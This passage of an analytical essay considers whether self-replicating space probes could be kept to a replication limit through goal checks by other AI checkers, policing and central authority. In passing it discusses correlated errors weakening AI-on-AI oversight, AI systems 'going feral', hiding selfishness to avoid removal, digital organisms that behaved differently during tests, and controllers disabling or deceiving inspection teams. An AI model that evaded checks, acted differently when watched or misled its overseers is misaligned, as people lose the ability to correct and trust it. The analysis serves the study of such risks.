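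Dung and Mai compared seven current methods of making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which a method might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several methods. They argue that a less reliable method is often worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions from the methods already in use. By this reasoning, a probe with thorough goal checks might gain more from a crude external limit than from another goal check.

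### Would more checkers help?

A controller could have several other controllers examine each successor. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds. This would remove drift that was effectively random, but not drift that affected all of the systems in the same way.

Current AI models often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

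Suppose each of two checkers misses a tenth of dangerous successors. If p is the chance that one checker misses a successor and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p<sup>2</sup> + rp(1 − p).

Each checker alone misses 10 per cent of dangerous successors. If their errors are uncorrelated, 1 per cent get past both. That share rises to 2.8 per cent with a correlation of 0.2 and to 7.9 per cent with a correlation of 0.77, where the second checker adds little to the first.

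Probes of the same lineage might do even worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or basic architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities improved. It warns that people may rely more on AI systems to check one another just as the systems' mistakes become harder to detect.

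These results don't measure how often two models would overlook the same flaw in a third model's goals, but they suggest that designers should not assume models miss flaws independently. Sending out several differently designed controllers would help, but it would also introduce the variation in goals that accurate copying is meant to prevent.

### Would intelligent replicators evolve blindly?

These calculations treat controllers as a population under selection, much like genes or microbes. Whether this approach suits intelligent agents is part of a wider dispute about AI.

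In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would shape advanced AI systems and tend to make them selfish. He thought AI systems in a competitive economy would meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in fitness), because companies and governments would adopt whichever systems best helped them beat their rivals. He expected those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking and to follow only weak moral constraints, and a replication limit is a constraint of this kind.

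In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but selection made many breeds meek and obedient because breeders often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Hendrycks thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits selection favours.

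They also borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them by small, undirected changes. AI development is much less Darwinian because engineers redesign systems in large steps, with some idea of what each change will do, and copy improvements from competitors, so lines of descent mix.

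Probes would be closer to the clear cases. A parent would build each probe, and borrowing a design from another lineage could take centuries. But a controller could still redesign its successors deliberately and in large steps.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. They concede that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would "go feral", as escaped animals do, and might then evolve by natural selection. They agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous. By this definition, a self-replicating probe would be feral as soon as it was too far away for its makers to control its copying.

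However, they doubt that feral AI systems would have to evolve blindly, and ask why superintelligent machines would submit to such a bumbling process. Intelligent systems that understood their situation might plan their own evolution, deciding which features to develop and which to remove. Goal checking is a version of this proposal in which the controllers act as breeders of their own descendants.

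However, each controller breeds only its own descendants. It can influence the transmission term within its own lineage, but not in a lineage 500 light years away that has stopped checking. If that lineage leaves more copies, the population changes even though nobody planned it and most controllers would have opposed it. Boudry and Friederich recognise a similar problem in markets, where competition can produce results that no company intended. But they point out that competition has made air travel safer, because passengers prefer safe airlines and governments regulate them. Probes would have no customers or regulators unless other probes filled those roles.

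Boudry and Friederich also consider whether a selfish system might hide its selfishness to avoid removal. They reply that this seems to assume the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. They add that Darwinian deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding effectively, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. One possible reason comes from Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which had no goals to hide but still evolved to stop replicating during his tests. Ofria noticed and responded, but he could see the whole population.

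### Wiley's test

Wiley thinks that people who worry about runaway replication by probes often imagine a mind much cruder than a human one, a mistake he calls biological bias. He proposes imagining a group of "brilliant and wise humans" exploring the Galaxy instead. He argues that if we can't imagine them turning into a cancer that consumes all matter, we should not expect it of equally intelligent probes.

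The test is a good answer to the fear that a single mutation will send a probe berserk. A wise crew would recognise a member who wanted to dismantle the Galaxy, and an equally intelligent probe should recognise an offspring that wanted to do so. But selection can act on differences too small for anyone to call abnormal.

Suppose human crews settle star after star for 5,000 generations under a rule of two children per couple. The colonies are too far apart to supervise one another. One colony decides that a third child is reasonable because its planet is large and empty. Its descendants take the same view and outnumber their neighbours, as Hardin would predict. Everyone could be brilliant and wise by ordinary standards, so this scenario easily passes Wiley's test.

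Wiley recommends treating human intelligence as the minimum for such probes, but they could be much better than people at checking what the founders of a rule intended. The colonists could read what the founders wrote about the rule, but could not ask them whether an empty planet justified an exception. A controller that carried an intact copy of the original controller could run the copy and ask, if it still wanted to know the answer.

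## Can probes that keep the limit stop those that do not?

Goal checking works only in lineages whose controllers still want to check. Policing, in which limit-keeping probes detect and stop limit-breaking ones, could also work on lineages that have stopped checking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason it might be necessary in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that beings who did nothing but work and multiply might displace those who value humour, friendship and play. The only two remedies he saw were to prevent such beings from arising or to change conditions so that they were no longer fitter. He thought prevention could play a supporting role at most, because although error-correcting codes could make copying errors negligible, growth, learning and new combinations of abilities would still occasionally produce the unwanted type.

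### How much policing is enough?

Suppose each limit-keeper leaves one surviving copy on average, and each limit-breaker would leave 1 + s if nobody interfered. If police destroy a fraction q of limit-breakers before they can copy themselves, the fitness of limit-breakers falls to (1 + s)(1 − q). It drops below that of limit-keepers when

q > s / (1 + s).

When s is 0.01, the police need to catch only about 1 per cent of limit-breakers in each generation. They must catch more than half if limit-breakers leave twice as many copies as limit-keepers, and more than 90 per cent if they leave ten times as many. Above these thresholds, selection favours the limit because controllers that value it less leave fewer copies, which makes the selection term in Price's equation negative. Accurate copying makes limit-breakers rarer, but any that arise keep their advantage.

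Probes that rarely exceed the limit are the hardest to identify, though they also need the least policing. In the earlier example, one controller takes its single opportunity to exceed the limit 1 per cent of the time and the other 3 per cent, so their records would usually be identical.

Limit-breakers can also overwhelm the police. Suppose the police in some region can destroy 1,000 limit-breakers every 500 years, and limit-breakers double in that time. An outbreak of 900 would shrink to 800, then 600, then 200, and then disappear. An outbreak of 1,100 would grow to 1,200, then 1,400, then 1,800, and keep growing faster.

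### A limit on one's own copies, or on everyone's

Whether probes that keep the limit police those that do not depends on exactly what their controllers want. If a controller wants only to make no more than k copies itself, its goal is still met when a neighbour makes a thousand, so it has no reason to intervene. The goal may even discourage policing, because any probes the controller built to stop the neighbour would count towards its own k. Limit-breakers could therefore take over even if every controller of this kind kept its own limit.

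A controller that wants the total number of probes to stay below N does have a reason to stop its neighbour from making extra copies, because they count towards the total as much as its own. But destroying an obedient probe reduces the total just as much as destroying one that breaks the limit. The controller also could not know the current total. Two controllers with different estimates could disagree about whether there were too many probes, and one might start destroying others as a precaution.

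Designers might do better to give controllers the goal of stopping any probe that makes more than k copies. Controllers would then target only offenders, and would only need to count the launches of probes close enough to watch.

Even probes able to enforce the limit would make mistakes. Suppose one probe in a million is a limit-breaker, and inspections catch every limit-breaker but also condemn one innocent probe in 10,000. Inspecting a million probes would then condemn about 100 innocent probes and one guilty one. Honest disagreements about what the limit is could do more harm. If only some probes received an order to tighten it, they would regard the rest as limit-breakers and attack them, and the rest would consider the attack unprovoked.

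Police probes would also need the means to disable other probes, so one that stopped recognising its own kind would be an especially dangerous predator. Chen and colleagues discuss a built-in "kill" code that would shut down a new probe if its program fell outside an accepted range, so that no other probe would have to attack it. But they warn that the code might only make a mutant break down more often.

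### Can a pursuer catch up?

Wiley doubted that mutant predators could catch ordinary probes, and his doubts apply equally when ordinary probes chase the mutants. He assumes that probes can meet only in star systems, because one could hardly catch another between stars at a tenth of the speed of light. A pursuer that stopped to copy itself less often than its targets could gain on those heading in one direction, but the targets would spread out in many directions.

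Suppose limit-breakers advance at an average of 10 per cent of the speed of light, including stops, and a pursuer averages 11 per cent. If the limit-breakers have a head start of d light years, the pursuer needs d / (0.11 − 0.10) years to catch them, so a head start of 100 light years takes 10,000 years to close. If limit-breakers double every 500 years and have enough empty stars, one probe will have become 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, by then. The pursuer will have travelled 1,100 light years to catch one branch of the lineage.

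| Head start (light years) | Pursuer's speed (% of light speed) | Years to intercept | Limit-breakers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 50 | 11 | 5,000 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 11 | 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 15 | 2,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 4 |

A pursuer could go faster by not stopping. But if half of the remaining probes fail every 5 light years, as in the earlier example of a race to the frontier, only one in a million would get 100 light years without repairs.

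Pursuers could instead multiply on the way. Stopping a million limit-breakers might take a comparable number of pursuers, which a strict replication limit would forbid. Designers could exempt pursuers from the limit during a pursuit, but selection would then favour those that kept finding reasons to pursue other probes.

Limit-breakers would eventually run out of new stars, because the Galaxy is finite. Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would then wipe out defenceless prey, but he questions the assumption that the prey are defenceless. Limit-breakers that had filled half the Galaxy could probably defend themselves, and might outnumber the probes policing them.

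### If limit-keepers already hold the stars ahead

A radio warning travels ten times as fast as these limit-breakers, so one sent by a limit-keeper 100 light years behind would overtake them in about 111 years. Limit-keepers already at the stars ahead could then prepare. A limit-breaker travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to fly 10 light years, while a warning sent at its launch takes 10, which leaves 90 years to prepare. On arrival, the limit-breaker would have to build its factory within reach of a probe that already had one.

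The defenders wouldn't have to stop every arrival. If each limit-breaker launches n probes and a fraction e of them settle and replicate, the lineage shrinks as long as n × e is less than 1. Defenders would have to stop more than 90 per cent of arrivals if each limit-breaker launched ten probes, and more than 98.4 per cent if it launched 64.

*AGI and Lock-in* reaches a similar conclusion about a dominant institution, which might have to prevent unauthorised space travel because anyone who got away could build up a rival civilisation. But this probably wouldn't be a danger if the institution already controlled all the accessible resources in space.

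A very strict limit would therefore make policing harder. Guarding every star in the Galaxy takes at least 100 billion probes, so capping the whole population at a million would leave almost every star open to probes that break the limit. A cap of one probe per star would be much easier to enforce.

A limit-breaker that arises at the frontier can spread into a widening region that limit-keepers have never reached, so none are there to stop it. Wiley describes a "predator shadow" of this kind, a part of the Galaxy that ordinary probes never explore because predators appeared in their path.

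Limit-keepers might survive without policing anyone if settled stars were easy to defend. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. But an advantage for defenders would also protect limit-breakers that had already settled, so police could only turn away new arrivals. Bostrom points out that a group can be outcompeted without dying out, if its numbers hold steady while its share of the total population and resources keeps falling. This could happen to limit-keepers even if their own defences kept them safe.

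### Who pays for policing?

A lineage could obey the replication limit but leave the policing to others. Suppose policing reduces a lineage's surviving copies by 2 per cent in each generation, through battles and lost time. A lineage that obeyed the limit without policing would then have an advantage of about 2 per cent over lineages that did both. It could grow from one in a million probes to half of them in about 700 generations. Once too few probes policed the limit, limit-breakers would regain their advantage.

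The limit discourages this less than it discourages skipping goal checks, because a lineage directly loses copies when its police die in battle.

Policing might also fade because it had made limit-breakers scarce. Unlike the predators in Forgan's simulation, police could get their materials from asteroids, so they would survive the scarcity. But a lineage that stopped patrolling then would save resources and lose almost nothing, at least until the next outbreak.

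Police could punish lineages that don't help, but punishing also puts a lineage at a disadvantage, and some would leave it to others. The police could instead be allowed to settle the offender's star with a copy of their own. The extra copy would make up for the disadvantage of policing, but selection would then favour controllers that were quick to accuse their neighbours.

*Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, by the biologists Ratnieks and Wenseleers, describes sanctions with less of this problem. Soybean plants, for example, cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to supply nitrogen. Probes could similarly refuse to share spare parts or maps with a probe that breaks the limit, though this may not affect a probe that can build everything it needs.

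### How insects police one another

Honeybees show how effective policing can be. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers remove about 99 per cent of these eggs, according to *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load in Hemolymph*. By the earlier formula, probes that caught the same share of limit-breakers would cancel an almost hundredfold advantage in copying.

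Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of workers lay eggs in colonies with a queen. When a colony loses its queen and can't replace her, policing stops and about 40 per cent of workers lay. Their theory predicts that 54 per cent would lay without coercion. Losing a queen changes more than policing, so this comparison may exaggerate the effect of policing. But Wenseleers and Ratnieks also compared the honeybee with wasps that live in colonies in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective.

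Most worker bees don't even try to lay eggs, which *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls "acquiescence". Policing can remove the incentive to be selfish as well as suppress selfish behaviour. Bees evolved this restraint over many generations, but a probe's controller could work it out for itself. A controller that didn't value the limit at all might keep it if neighbours reliably destroyed surplus copies, though it would presumably stop keeping it once it was out of their reach.

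The bees' reasons for policing may not carry over to probes. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (0.25) than to other workers' sons (about 0.15). A worker who removes other workers' eggs therefore helps her closer relatives. Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of these species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of the 43 they produced less than 10 per cent of the males. Hammond and Keller think a more important reason for policing is that unchecked egg-laying by workers makes the colony less productive.

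Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a later, larger analysis that did find a link. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent in the rest. Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, though. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that in one ant species, workers from small, young colonies don't police eggs while those from large colonies do, even though relatedness stays the same as a colony grows.

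On either account, a honeybee that neglected policing would gain little, because other workers would still destroy her eggs. But a probe could neglect policing and still make every copy its limit allowed. A Japanese ant may be a better comparison, since all its females work and all reproduce without mating. The ecological review *Cancer* describes a lineage of cheaters in this species that lay more eggs and do little of the shared work.

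Some insects also evade policing. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, invade the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs that develop into more parasitic workers. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, they imitate the queen's chemical signals, so the hosts treat them as "false queens". The host colony loses its queen and eventually dies. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, the parasites behind this invasion all descend from a single worker. Since 1990 they have spread over about 275,000 square kilometres and destroyed thousands of colonies a year.

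A limit-breaking probe could inherit genuine identification codes from the parent or earlier ancestor that kept the limit, so it might not need to fake them. Police would have to count its launches or inspect its factory instead of relying on its signals.

### Policing under a single authority

Bostrom gives free riding as one reason to want central control. A million people may all hope that some way of life survives, but each can see that their contribution would hardly matter, so they use their resources for something else. Local authorities would not solve the problem, because a region that spent resources on restraint would fall behind regions that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. He defines this as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a government, a machine, a stable alliance or a moral code that provides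 for its own enforcement.

He thinks taxes and subsidies would often be more efficient than bans. For example, a probe might have to hand over ore or fuel for each surplus copy. If the police wrongly accused it, it would lose only some ore or fuel.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how an authority might staff its police with digital emulations of human brains. Related emulations could form a "superorganism" whose members would accept deletion to serve their shared aims. The authority could test one officer thoroughly, save it and run billions of copies. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before the old copy's values could drift.

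Groups that distrusted one another could form joint inspection teams, each with copies from every group. All members would see the same sensor data, and any of them could alert the outside world. Their messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Regular resets would reassure each group that the inspectors couldn't use what they learned to attack it.

Every probe could carry such a team in its computers, so lineages could no longer avoid policing by staying at home. But the team would run on hardware that the probe's controller or its ancestors had built, and the controller might switch the team off or feed it false data. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a watcher may not understand what a much more capable system is doing, so an institution might have to ban AI systems superior to its own. That ban would be hard to enforce on a controller redesigning itself at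 a distant star.

Shulman's police could enforce a liberal constitution, but he warns that they could also enforce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war, since they could accept losing 90 per cent of their members if they could quickly replace them.

A singleton could set the rules for a whole galaxy, but it could not direct the police from one place. If a report travels at the speed of light and help at a tenth of it, help from 10 light years away arrives 110 years after an offence. Limit-breakers that double every 500 years will not yet have doubled. Help from 100 light years away takes 1,100 years, by which time one limit-breaker has become four or five. Help from 1,000 light years away takes 11,000 years, long enough for one to become about four million. Police would therefore have to be neighbours who acted on their own judgment,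 and help would arrive too late for a large region that had stopped policing.

Bostrom regards enforcement over such distances as a technical problem. Where police can't reach, the singleton would rely on giving all its colonisers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law that they pass on the same desire. As technology improved, they would have to check their offspring's goals more strictly, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

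The chance of defection would also have to keep falling. If a hundred billion probes each built a replacement every 1,000 years, with a 10<sup>−13</sup> chance of producing a limit-breaker each time, the expected number of limit-breakers would be 0.01 every 1,000 years, or 10,000 in a billion years. If improving technology halved the chance every 1,000 years, the expected total would never exceed 0.02, however long the probes kept building replacements. But if technology stopped improving after 10,000 years, the chance would level off at about a thousandth of its original value, and the expected total over a billion years would be about ten.

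Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone widespread colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable. Shulman likewise thinks emulations would have to solve their coordination problems before they dispersed in space, because doing so afterwards would no longer be feasible.
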